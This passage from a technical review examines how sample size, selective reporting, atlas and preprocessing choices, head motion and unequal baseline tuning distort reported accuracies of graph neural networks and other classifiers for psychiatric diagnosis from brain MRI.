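In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured how far off the usual error bars are. He simulated two groups that a support vector machine could separate with about 75% accuracy, then compared the accuracy estimated by cross-validation with the model's accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He did this 1,000 times for each sample size, using two forms of cross-validation. One left out a single case at a time, and the other used 50 random splits with 20% of the cases held out. The bars below should contain about 90% of the errors, so they are a little narrower than 95% intervals.

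| Sample | Usual bar, leave-one-out | Actual error | Usual bar, 50 splits | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Random splits gave slightly better estimates of accuracy than leaving out one case at a time, but far worse error bars. Using fifty splits shrinks the usual error bar by a factor of about seven, even though it adds no people to the sample. Varoquaux then replaced the support vector machine with the best possible classifier, fixed in advance, and the errors in estimated accuracy were almost the same. So most of the uncertainty came from who happened to be in the sample, and a more stable learning method wouldn't have removed it.

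Errors were no smaller with real scans. In earlier experiments on brain images, Varoquaux and his colleagues had found errors of at least 10 points in both directions. He also looked at a public competition to recognise schizophrenia from structural and functional MRI. The organisers scored every entry on two groups, of 30 and 28 people, and an entry's two scores often differed by around 15 points. As a rule of thumb, he suggests errors of ±15 points for 30 people, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, and he warns that the real errors may be larger.

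### Comparing two models on the same people

A team that tests its new network and the baseline on the same people gets a more precise comparison than the intervals above suggest, because a test group full of easy cases raises both accuracies. The team can therefore analyze the difference between the two accuracies in each split, but these differences are not independent because the splits overlap.

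Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction known as the corrected resampled t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean difference over $J$ splits, $s^2$ is the variance of those differences, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and test sets. The ordinary t-test has only $1/J$ in the brackets. Ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation give $J$ = 100 and $n_2/n_1$ = 1/9, so the bracketed term grows from 0.01 to 0.121 and the standard error becomes about 3.5 (√12.1) times as large.

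Suppose the new network is two points better on average, and the 100 differences have a standard deviation of five points. The ordinary standard error is 0.5 points, so $t$ is 4 and the gain looks clearly significant. The corrected standard error is 1.74 points, so $t$ is only 1.15, well short of the 1.98 needed for significance at the 5% level. More repeats would barely reduce the corrected standard error, because the term $n_2/n_1$ stays the same however often the team reshuffles its participants.

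The correction is an approximation. It assumes that the correlation between the results of two splits equals the share of people held out for testing, which Nadeau and Bengio call naive. They also derived the correction for random splits rather than repeated ten-fold cross-validation. But in their simulations, which compared two simple classifiers on 500 samples of 300 cases each, the ordinary test found differences that weren't there far more often than it should have, while the corrected test did so at about the right rate or slightly less often.

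McNemar's test takes a simpler route. It needs a single test group and looks only at the people on whom the two models disagree. If $n_{01}$ people are misclassified by model A alone and $n_{10}$ by model B alone, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses this version of the test. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) leaves out the −1, which makes the test slightly more lenient.

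With 100 test people, a three-point gain cannot pass McNemar's test at the 5% level, which requires a statistic of about 3.84. Even if the new network corrects three of the baseline's mistakes and makes no new ones, the statistic is only 4/3 in Dietterich's version, or 3 in the more lenient version without a continuity correction. The smallest gain that can pass Dietterich's version is six points.

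With 871 people, whether a gain in accuracy is significant depends on how often the two models disagree. A one-point gain, or nine people, is significant only if the models disagree about 15 people or fewer. The limit is 65 people for a two-point gain and 162 for a three-point gain. Two networks that were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would disagree about roughly 366 people. Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so they disagree less often, and a three-point gain on this dataset might be significant. A one-point gain almost certainly isn't. To check, a reader needs the number of disagreements as well as the two published accuracies.

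Dietterich points out that McNemar's test ignores how much the result would change with a different training set or random start. Testing all 871 people would also mean pooling predictions from models trained on overlapping sets, which the formula doesn't allow for. Still, he found McNemar's test the only acceptable choice for methods that can be trained only once. For methods that can be trained ten times, he recommends five repeats of two-fold cross-validation, with a test designed for that procedure. He says that researchers should never use the uncorrected t-test on random splits. Even a sound test can give different results for different random splits of the same data, a problem that Bouckaert and Frank (2004) examined in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*.

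Such tests are still not routine for graph networks in general. Da Costa and Modenesi (2026) complain in *GRAPHNETZ* that benchmark papers often report single figures even when the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. They trained four standard GNNs, including a GCN and a GAT, on ten tasks from different fields, with ten random starts each. No GNN ranked significantly above another across the ten tasks, although ten tasks are too few to detect a small advantage. On three well-known citation networks, 10 of 18 pairwise differences were significant, so one architecture can do better on one dataset without being better in general. None of the tasks used brain scans, and their confidence intervals cover only the random starts, not the choice of test cases.

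### Picking the best of many tries

Chance does more damage when a team can choose among results. Take a model with a true accuracy of 65% and a test group of 100 people, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points. Statistical theory puts the best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution at 1.87 standard errors above the mean, on average. The best of 20 tries will therefore show about

65 + 1.87 × 4.8 ≈ 74%,

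although no try was any better than the others. With the 180 combinations of atlas, threshold, network and pooling counted earlier, the best would show about 78%. With 871 test people, the best of 20 would show only 68%.

Those figures are too high for a single team, because it tests every version of its model on the same people, so the results aren't independent. Most versions will misclassify a patient whose scan looks like a typical control's. If the results of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 20 falls from 74% to about 71%, and with a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 69%. Some versions may also be better than others, so part of the gain from choosing the best may be real. Twenty teams that each recruit their own 100 people come much closer to the independent case. If only the most successful team publishes, readers will see something near 74%.

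Varoquaux tested how much accuracy can vary by chance, using scans of one person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every second session, so that no method could do better than 50% except by chance, and then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%. A researcher who ran all the combinations on those four sessions and published only the best result would have claimed 71% accuracy when there was no signal to find. Scans within a session resemble each other, so four sessions hold less information than the same number of independent scans would. The average accuracy also shifted from one subset of sessions to another, so the 71% reflects a subset that happened to give high accuracies as well as the choice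 of the best method.

### Small samples drawn from a large one

The most direct test of how sample size affects accuracy in psychiatric diagnosis is *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021). The study used structural MRI, which shows the brain's anatomy, so its accuracies don't carry over to functional connectivity, but the effect of sample size should. The data came from a competition in which 49 teams tried to recognise depression in 2,240 people and reached accuracies between 60% and 65% on a large test set. Flint and colleagues balanced the groups at 934 patients and 934 controls, and their support vector machine classified 61% correctly.

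They then imitated a field full of small studies. For every sample size from 4 to 150 they drew 1,000 random samples and trained and tested a new model on each, leaving out one person at a time. With 20 people, the accuracies ran from 10% to 95%. With 100 people they ran from 35% to 81%, and 2% of the samples reached 70% or more. (The abstract gives a maximum of 75% for 100 people.)

To find out whether small training sets or small test sets were to blame, they varied one at a time:

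- When they trained on 20 people and tested on 300, accuracies ranged from 32% to 69%. Training on 100 people narrowed this to between 51% and 70%. Small training sets produced some poor models but no spectacular ones.
- When they trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on groups of 20, accuracies ranged from 35% to 95%, and 30% of the groups gave 70% or more. With groups of 100 the range was 51% to 79%, and 13% of the groups gave 70% or more.

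The 13% is higher than expected, because a model that is right 61% of the time would reach 70% accuracy in only about 4% of tests on 100 random people. All the small test groups came from the same 300 people, who were probably, by chance, a bit easier to classify than the rest.

Another 48 versions of the analysis gave the same pattern, as did a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans, so the cause is not peculiar to depression or support vector machines. Flint and colleagues conclude that a large test set, unlike a large training set alone, protects against inflated accuracies. They also found that accuracy stopped improving beyond about 30 people in the training set, but this may not hold for GNNs, which have more to learn from extra data.

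### The dispute over how many people are enough

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets, with about 50,000 people in total, to estimate how many people researchers need to link the brain to differences in ability or symptoms. In the main analysis, of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a single brain measure and a trait was 0.01, and the strongest that held up in new data was 0.16. With 25 people, the 99% interval around a correlation was ±0.52, so two studies of that size could easily find strong links in opposite directions. Significant results replicated about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people and 25% of the time with almost 2,000.

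Diagnostic networks combine thousands of connections. Models that used many brain measures at once did better, with correlations of up to 0.39 in new data. But their correlations averaged 0.46 in the data used to build them and only 0.17 in new people.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) objected to that comparison in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS are brain-wide association studies). They argued that a model always fits its own training data too well, so researchers should not use that fit to estimate the effect. When they used cross-validation instead, the inflation disappeared on average. In a dataset of young adults scanned on one machine, samples of 75 to 500 were enough for replicable results on five of six measures. They agreed that estimates from small samples still vary widely and that selective publication can then bias the published results.

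Marek's group replied to Spisak's comment in Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023). They ran Spisak's code on 64 combinations of brain measure and trait in the larger and more varied sample of children. Of these combinations, 31% replicated with 1,000 people in the training set, 14% with 500, and none with 75. They accept that a minority of strong effects replicate in small samples, but they consider Spisak's six measures (age and five closely related cognitive scores) unrepresentative.

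Both sides can be right, because the number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, and they studied different effects in different samples. Neither studied diagnosis. If scores follow a normal distribution, Flint's 61% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between score and diagnosis, which is within the range Marek and colleagues found for their better models. Testing about 160 people would usually be enough to show that such a model beats guessing, but distinguishing it from a model with 63% accuracy would take more than 9,000 people per model if each were tested on different people.

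### Why small studies report higher accuracies

Reported accuracy often falls as samples grow, even though more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. Varoquaux found this pattern in 642 brain-imaging studies, with a median sample of 89, gathered from several reviews and a literature search. Flint and colleagues cite an analysis that found correlations between sample size and balanced accuracy of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for ADHD. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports correlations of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and, after excluding one outlier, −0.59 for first episodes.

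Chance makes as many small studies too low as too high, so it inflates their average reported accuracy only if the high results are more likely to be published. Suppose every model has a true accuracy of 60% and journals accept only results significantly better than guessing. A study that tests 40 people then needs at least 27 correct, or 67.5%. About one in five such studies will reach that by luck, and each will overstate the true accuracy by at least 7.5 percentage points. A study of 1,000 people needs only about 53%, so nearly all of them are published and their average stays at 60%. Marek and colleagues describe the same problem for correlations, and note that a stricter significance threshold makes it worse because only the most inflated results pass.

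Patients may also be easier to tell from controls in small studies. A single clinic can recruit patients of similar age with clear-cut symptoms and scan them all on one machine, while a large consortium takes in many kinds of patients and scanners. Suppose patients and controls differ by one standard deviation on some brain measure. The best cut-off then classifies 69% of them correctly. If stricter recruitment cuts the standard deviation within each group by 30%, the same difference between the groups yields 76%. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that a study of more severely depressed people will find a larger standardised difference from controls even if the underlying biology is the same. In samples they drew from a large British dataset of middle-aged and older people, the measured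 effect of age on brain volume was 60% larger when they favoured the two ends of the age range than when they used a bell-shaped spread of ages.

An accuracy of 76% from such a study would be real, but only for people like its participants. It would not be evidence that the network was better than one that scored 69% on a mixed sample. Readers can rarely tell from the published figures whether a high accuracy reflects a uniform sample, luck or selective publication. Flint's experiment shows that luck alone can produce one, because its small samples were drawn at random from the same pool and were not designed to be more uniform than the whole. A more varied sample doesn't always lower accuracy, and Varoquaux cites a study of autism in which pooling data from many sites improved prediction.

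## Experiments that change the atlas, preprocessing or graph construction

The 20-point gap between two teams' GCNs on the same depression cohort suggests how much data preparation and network design can matter. Pervaiz, Vidaurre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* that the field has no single accepted way to turn scans into predictions, and they ran more than 9,000 variants. To measure the effect of one choice, a team has to change only that choice and keep the people and the model the same. Few experiments do this with both GNNs and psychiatric patients, so some of the best evidence comes from simpler models or healthy volunteers.

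### A comparison of 240 pipelines

Dadi, Rahim and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking functional connectome-based predictive models for resting-state fMRI*, combined eight ways of dividing the brain into regions, three connectivity measures and ten classifiers, none of them a GNN. Their data included 866 people from ABIDE and 142 from COBRE. They trained each pipeline on a random 75% of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. They compared each pipeline with the average of all pipelines on the same split, so an unusually easy test group gave no pipeline an advantage.

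The connectivity measures were ordinary correlation, partial correlation and a tangent-space measure. Partial correlation is what remains of the link between two regions after removing what the other regions can account for. The tangent-space measure describes how a person departs from the group:

$$T_i=\log\left(\bar\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_i\,\bar\Sigma^{-1/2}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is the person's covariance matrix (like the correlation matrix, but keeping the size of each region's fluctuations), $\bar\Sigma$ is the average matrix of the training group, and log is the matrix logarithm. With a single region, the formula is the logarithm of the person's variance divided by the average variance. A person with average variance gets 0, one with twice the average gets 0.69, and one with half gets −0.69.

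Regions defined from functional scans tended to give better predictions than anatomical atlases such as AAL. The tangent-space measure tended to beat both kinds of correlation, and simple linear classifiers such as logistic regression did best. Replacing a poor classifier with a good one could raise the AUC by more than 0.1. Changing the regions or connectivity measure had a smaller effect. For example, with the tangent-space measure and logistic regression, regions learned from the training scans gave a median AUC of 0.711 on ABIDE and 0.862 on COBRE, compared with 0.697 and 0.839 for a ready-made functional atlas.

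The random split mattered more than that. On ABIDE, the AUC of the best pipeline ranged from 0.66 to 0.756 over the middle 90% of the splits, although only the choice of people in the test group changed. Dadi and colleagues therefore present their recommendations as good defaults and say that no pipeline is strictly better than the others.

*Ensemble learning with 3D convolutional neural networks for connectome-based prediction* (2018) ranks the choices differently, with the definition of regions as the most important. The disagreement may come partly from the options each study compared. Dadi and colleagues included weak classifiers, such as one that copies the diagnosis of the most similar person in the training group, which makes the choice of classifier look important. A team choosing between two good classifiers may gain more from its choice of atlas.

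### Anatomical and functional atlases in graph networks

A recent comparison on ABIDE seems to show a much larger atlas effect for GNNs. In *Beyond Anatomy*, Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026) selected 200 autistic people and 200 controls, using 280 for training, 60 to monitor training and the other 60 for testing. A GCN was 73.3% accurate with the anatomical AAL atlas and 84.0% accurate with MSDL, a functional atlas of 39 regions. An ensemble of five GATs reached 95.0%.

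The 10.7-point difference between the two GCNs can't be attributed to the atlas, because the MSDL network also had three layers instead of two and an extra step that rescales the values between layers. Its input was also smaller, with 741 possible connections instead of 6,670. Madani and colleagues list these differences and treat the result as a comparison of whole pipelines.

All three accuracies supposedly come from the same 60 people, so each person accounts for 1.67 percentage points. The reported 84.0% doesn't fit a group of that size, since 50 correct answers would give 83.3% and 51 would give 85.0%. If the functional atlas network classified six more people correctly than the anatomical one, the gain would be significant under McNemar's test only if the functional network was also right about everyone the anatomical one classified correctly. The team warns that test results may have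 influenced which version of the ensemble it kept. The interval it calculates for the ensemble's 95.0%, or 57 of 60 people, is 86.3% to 98.3%, which doesn't account for any effect of that selection.

The same paper also reports an experiment on 1,035 people from ABIDE that used different preprocessing and a third atlas. A network that combined graph attention and graph convolution was 58.3% accurate, compared with 69.4% for a support vector machine. Madani and colleagues could not confirm that the test data stayed out of the site correction in this experiment, so leakage may have affected these accuracies too. Still, a reader who saw only the 95.0% would get a very different idea of how well GNNs perform on ABIDE.

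Alotaibi, Alhothali and Ali (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of the atlas in *Multi-atlas ensemble graph neural network model for major depressive disorder detection*. They trained the same kind of GAT on REST-meta-MDD four times, each time with a different atlas, and then combined the four networks' predictions by vote. Their main sample had 810 patients and 753 controls from 16 sites, and they repeated the experiment on the 470 people from the largest site.

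Alotaibi and colleagues also tried enlarging the training data with SMOTE, which invents new cases between real ones. It takes one person's data $X_0$ and the data $X$ of a similar person with the same diagnosis, and creates $X_0+g\,(X-X_0)$, where $g$ is a random number between 0 and 1. They split the data before doing this and kept the invented cases out of the test group. If they had split the data afterwards, a blend of a test patient and a training patient could have ended up in the training data.

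| Atlas | 16 sites | 16 sites, SMOTE | One site | One site, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosenbach, 160 regions | 61.9% | 61.9% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| AAL, 116 | 64.5% | 64.0% | 58.9% | 61.7% |
| Craddock, 200 | 65.5% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Harvard-Oxford, 112 | 66.4% | 64.3% | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Vote of all four | 68.9% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 69.8% |

The best and worst atlases differed in accuracy by 3.5 to 4.6 points across 16 sites and by 8.5 to 10.9 points at one site. The ranking of the atlases also changed. The Dosenbach atlas came last across the 16 sites but first at the single site without SMOTE, and Harvard-Oxford was best in the first column and worst in the last. An atlas chosen by testing all four at one hospital would therefore have been a poor choice for data from 16. Some of this change in ranking is probably chance, since an accuracy measured on 470 people has a margin of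 error of about four points.

The majority vote beat the best single atlas in every column, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. That consistency makes a real gain likely, but the abstract overstates it. Its 75.8% accuracy comes from the best of ten folds, and the average was 69.5%. Alotaibi and colleagues also chose majority voting because, of three ways to combine the networks, it did best on the test folds. The other two gave gains of 2.0 and 2.4 points, compared with 4.1. Their t-tests wrongly treat the ten folds as independent.

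It's also unclear whether the gain comes from using four atlases or from using four networks. Averaging several networks usually helps because they make partly different mistakes, even on the same input. The paper doesn't test this by training four GATs on the Craddock atlas from different random starts and combining their votes, which would have separated the two explanations. SMOTE itself changed the accuracy on the 16 sites by only −2.1 to +0.6 points, and none of the differences was significant.

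### Node features, message passing and pooling

After choosing an atlas, a team must decide what to put in the graph and how to process it. *BrainGB* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested these decisions one at a time on four datasets, none of them psychiatric. Two tasks were to predict a person's sex from fMRI, one was to recognise early HIV infection from fMRI, and one was to recognise Parkinson's disease from diffusion MRI, which traces the brain's wiring. The table omits the HIV results because that dataset covers only 70 people and its AUCs had standard deviations of up to 19 points across runs.

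| Choice | Option | Sex, 503 people | Parkinson's, 754 people | Sex, 7,901 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node features | Connection profile | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| | One number for the region's links | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | A label for the region only | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Message passing | Neighbours' features, weighted by edge strength | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| | Own and neighbours' features side by side | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
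| Pooling | Mean of all regions | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| | All regions side by side | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Node features made the largest difference. In the sample of 7,901 children, using each region's connection profile as its features gave an AUC 23 points higher than the next best option, and a network given only the identity of each region did no better than chance. Message passing added six to nine points, and concatenating the regions' features instead of averaging them added two to six.

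The best options all let the original correlations reach the last layer with less blending. The connection profile contains these correlations, side-by-side message passing keeps a region's own features separate from its neighbours', and side-by-side pooling keeps every region separate to the end. Their success raises the question of how much the graph itself contributes.

In the same benchmark, the support vector machine was 89.4% accurate on the 7,901 children, while the best message-passing network was 83.2% accurate. Cui and colleagues nevertheless write that GNNs clearly beat the simpler models on these data by about two points, because they compare AUCs (0.919 for a GNN against 0.894 for the support vector machine). But for the support vector machine and the other simple models, AUC and accuracy are identical to two decimal places. The team probably computed these AUCs from final yes-or-no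 classifications rather than scores, which usually makes them too low.

### How many regions and how many edges

In *NeuroGraph*, Said, Derr and colleagues (2023) varied the size and density of brain graphs from healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project, an American study with unusually long scans. They built graphs with 100, 400 or 1,000 regions, kept the strongest 5%, 10% or 20% of the connections, and trained ten types of GNN on each version. The table shows the average accuracy of the ten types at telling men from women.

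| Regions | 5% of connections | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| 400 | 71.9% | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 75.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 regions raised accuracy by six to eight points. Keeping 5% of the connections instead of 20% raised it by between one and a half and three points. Said and colleagues used one fixed split with about 216 people in the test set, so a single accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of almost six points, and the effect of density could easily be noise. The effect of density also depended heavily on the network. With 1,000 regions, one GNN's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 61.6% when the graph became denser, while a ChebNet's rose from 59.1% to 76.7%. Six of the ten networks did best with the sparsest graph and four with the densest.

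The node features mattered far more here too. Average accuracy was 67% to 73% with connection profiles, depending on the number of regions, and 50% to 52% with the raw fMRI signal. Adding the raw signal to the connection profiles lowered accuracy to between 51% and 53%.

An ordinary neural network without message passing reached 86.7% on the same task, higher than all ten standard GNNs at the settings Said and colleagues had chosen. Only their own GNN, which passes the original features to its final layers, scored higher, at 89.1%. They conclude that GNNs are superior to ordinary networks, but their results support this only for the GNN they designed.

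Later work has followed only some of this advice. Connection profiles are now standard, and both the 2025 depression study and the 2026 autism study use them. Sparse graphs are also common, and Chan and colleagues note that all three GNN benchmarks they reviewed found an advantage in dropping at least half of the connections. Side-by-side pooling has been adopted less widely. Alotaibi and colleagues and Madani and colleagues both averaged over all regions instead, which performed worse in BrainGB.

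The advice to use 1,000 regions probably doesn't transfer to ABIDE. Dadi and colleagues found that predictions stopped improving at around 150 regions. A scan in the Human Connectome Project has 1,200 images, while the ABIDE scans in Dadi's study had between 78 and 316. The random error of a correlation near zero is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of images, which is 0.03 for 1,200 images and 0.11 for 78. The real errors are larger because successive images resemble each other. Using more regions also means estimating more correlations, and each is noisier because smaller regions average over fewer voxels. Even in *NeuroGraph*, 400 regions worked slightly better than 1,000 for recognising which task a person was doing in the scanner.

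### Preprocessing and head motion

Researchers have argued for years about global signal regression, which removes the average signal of the whole brain from every region. It takes out some of the noise from breathing and movement but may also remove real brain activity. Dadi and colleagues got about the same AUCs on all five datasets whether they used a low-pass filter (which removes fast fluctuations) alone, the same filter with global signal regression, or neither. They suggest that the classifier learns to ignore the noise by itself.

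This result may not hold for GNNs. Global signal regression lowers most correlations and turns some of them negative, so it can change which connections remain after thresholding. A linear model that receives every correlation can adapt to this, but a GNN can't pass messages along an edge that thresholding has removed.

Head motion is a more serious problem, because it differs between patients and controls. Movement typically strengthens the measured correlations between nearby regions and weakens those between distant ones, so a network can use these changes to recognise patients. In *Extracting interpretable signatures of whole-brain dynamics through systematic comparison*, Bryant, Aquino and colleagues (2024) measured how far each person's head moved from one image to the next. People with autism, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder moved significantly more than controls, but adults with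 ADHD did not.

A classifier can use even a small difference in movement to tell patients from controls. If patients moved 0.3 standard deviations more than controls on average, a cut-off on movement alone would classify about 56% of people correctly in balanced groups. That is too low for a good diagnosis, but it is about six points above chance, and many published gains over a baseline are smaller.

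*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* describes a test of whether a trained model relies on movement. Even a perfect diagnostic model would give higher scores to people who move more, because more of them are patients. The test therefore shuffles the movement values among participants in a way that preserves the link between movement and diagnosis. If the model's scores follow the real movement values more closely than nearly all the shuffled ones, the scores are related to movement in a way that diagnosis doesn't explain. The paper applies the test to a logistic regression trained on 866 people from ABIDE. This model tended to give higher probabilities of autism to people who had moved more.

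Some studies use movement deliberately. *Identifying individuals with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder based on temporal variability* describes a model with head motion among its inputs. Its accuracy dropped to 74.2% without the motion data. Restlessness is a symptom of ADHD, so movement may be a fair clue to the diagnosis, but clinicians can observe it without a scanner.

Studies usually exclude people who moved too much during the scan, which changes the sample. Bryant and colleagues dropped everyone whose average movement was above 0.55 millimetres. In ABIDE, this removed 36 autistic people (6.6% of that group) and 23 controls (3.8%). The autistic people who remain may differ from those excluded in age or in how autism affects them. A stricter limit further reduces the effect of movement on the data but leaves a less typical group of patients.

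Bryant and colleagues also compared 14 measures of the link between two regions, using the same people and the same type of support vector machine. Each measure represented a family of similar ones, and some could detect relationships that a correlation misses. The results generally support the simple linear measures that most teams already use. Properties of the signal within single regions, which require no connectivity, also did surprisingly well.

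### Running every combination

Changing one choice at a time can mislead when the choices interact, as they did for the ChebNet, which performed better with dense graphs. Cui and colleagues counted 375 possible designs but reported results for fewer than 20, because they varied each part of the network while keeping the others at settings that had worked well. Other fixed settings might have changed which options performed best.

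A study could realistically choose among four preprocessing pipelines, five atlases, three connectivity measures and five thresholds, which gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 300 combinations, not counting the choice of network. Most papers report one of them. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible combinations and reports every result. Testing 300 combinations with five-fold cross-validation and ten random starts means training 15,000 networks, which is feasible for small GNNs but takes a lot of compute for large ones.

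With all 300 results, readers could see whether a reported 75% was typical or near the top of a range centred on 66%. They could also see how much each choice mattered on average and whether its effect depended on the others. If a team also ran its baseline on every combination, it could report how often the GNN won. A new network that beats a support vector machine in 290 of 300 combinations has much better support than one that wins in 160, even if both win by three points in their authors' preferred combination. Dadi and colleagues came close to this with their 240 pipelines. Their main figures show only the combinations in which the other choices were good, but an appendix covers all of them and leads to similar conclusions.

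The results of a multiverse analysis still depend on which options it includes. Adding five poor atlases would lower the average accuracy and widen the range, but we would learn nothing about the good ones. The 300 results would also come from the same participants. If the patients moved more in the scanner than the controls, all 300 accuracies could be too high, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

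## Benchmarks that tune every model equally

A team that proposes a new GNN also decides which simpler models to compare it with and how much work to put into them. Chan and colleagues list 73 such comparisons, and the new model beat its baseline in all of them. We would expect this pattern if teams worked harder on their own designs. Since 2022, several groups have given every model the same participants, the same test and a similar search for good settings. In these comparisons, GNNs have mostly performed about as well as simpler models.

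### How a weak baseline creates a gain

Researchers must choose settings for every model, such as the penalty for misclassifying training examples in a support vector machine, or the number of layers, learning rate and edge threshold in a GNN. For example, a support vector machine might score 64% with the software's default settings and 68% after tuning, while a tuned GNN scores 69%. A team that tunes only the GNN will report a gain of five points, although only one point comes from the architecture. El Gazzar and colleagues list unequal tuning among the field's most common problems, along with choosing settings by their accuracy on the final test set.

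Copying a baseline's accuracy from an earlier paper is even riskier. The accuracies of the two GCNs tested on the same depression cohort differed by almost 20 points, so a team that copied the lower one could claim a gain of that size for a network no better than the other GCN.

In *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, Han, Su and colleagues (2025) say that papers often omit comparisons with simple models. They cite four examples, though one of these, BrainGB, did test a support vector machine. Han, Su and colleagues also point out that papers with simple baselines contradict each other. In the BrainGNN paper, support vector machines and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) beat the graph models in some tests, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, ordinary neural networks without message passing) did badly. In the NeuroGraph paper, MLPs clearly beat most of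 the graph models and random forests were weaker.

MLPs look very weak in the first paper but like the strongest baseline in the second. The papers used different data and tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But when Han and colleagues tuned the models themselves, both MLPs and logistic regression did well at diagnosing autism and telling men from women. Poor tuning is therefore a likely reason for the MLPs' bad results in the BrainGNN paper.

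### Eight models on autism and depression

El Gazzar and colleagues compared five GNNs with three baselines that don't use a graph. Three of the GNNs (GCN, GAT and GIN) received ordinary thresholded brain graphs, with correlations computed over the whole scan. The other two received each region's signal over time. One, a spatio-temporal GCN, used the same kind of graph, and the other, an adaptive version, learned its own graph during training. Among the baselines, the MLP and the support vector machine received a list of correlations, while the one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN) slid short filters along the regional signals to find patterns in time.

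The team used validation data to search for each model's best settings and then ran five-fold cross-validation. Within each fold, it set aside 15% of the people in the training set to choose which version of the trained network to keep. The table shows the balanced accuracies.

| Model | Uses a graph | Autism, 1,207 people | Depression, 1,453 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Yes | 67.6% | 62.6% |
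| GIN | Yes | 68.5% | 62.7% |
| GAT | Yes | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Spatio-temporal GCN | Yes | 65.3% | 58.2% |
| Adaptive spatio-temporal GCN | Learns it | 67.8% | 60.7% |
| 1D CNN | No | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| Support vector machine | No | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| MLP | No | 66.6% | 58.4% |

The 1D CNN came first on both disorders, but its lead is too small to show that it is the better model. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.5 points just from which people were included. On depression, the 1D CNN beat the GAT by 0.3 points. The table contains an error larger than that lead, because the 1D CNN's published sensitivity and specificity average about 64.1%, not the 63.2% listed. After a thorough search for good settings, the five GNNs had no visible advantage over a support vector machine.

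They also show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. All three ordinary GNNs beat the MLP on depression by more than four points. A paper with the MLP as its only baseline could have reported this gap as evidence for message passing.

To test whether GNNs needed more data, the team trained the models to tell men from women using data from UK Biobank, a British health study of half a million people. They used training sets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 people and always tested on the same 500 others. The 1D CNN performed best with the smaller training sets, most clearly those of 500 and 1,000 people, but the adaptive GNN caught up at 5,000.

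This is awkward for the usual argument for GNNs. A network that starts with the right graph should need less data, because it doesn't have to discover which regions work together. Here the GNN that caught up was the one that ignored the correlation graph. It gives each region a short list of learned numbers, stacks these lists in a matrix $E$, and computes the graph as

$$\hat A = I+\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{ReLU}(EE^{T}))$$

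Two regions with similar lists get a strong edge. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and softmax scales each region's edges so that they add up to 1. The identity matrix $I$ connects each region to itself. The graph is the same for every person, so individual differences enter the model only through the signals. Learning a graph this way takes many examples, and few clinical datasets have 5,000 people.

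Noisy diagnoses or uninformative scans may also limit every model to about the same accuracy, which would hide any real difference between architectures. *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* (Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. Its support vector machines and GCN averaged 61% accuracy on depression, but the same methods reached 73–81% when predicting sex. This limit can't explain everything, though, because GNNs didn't outperform the other models in UK Biobank even when predicting sex, which is a much cleaner label than a psychiatric diagnosis.

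### Removing the edges

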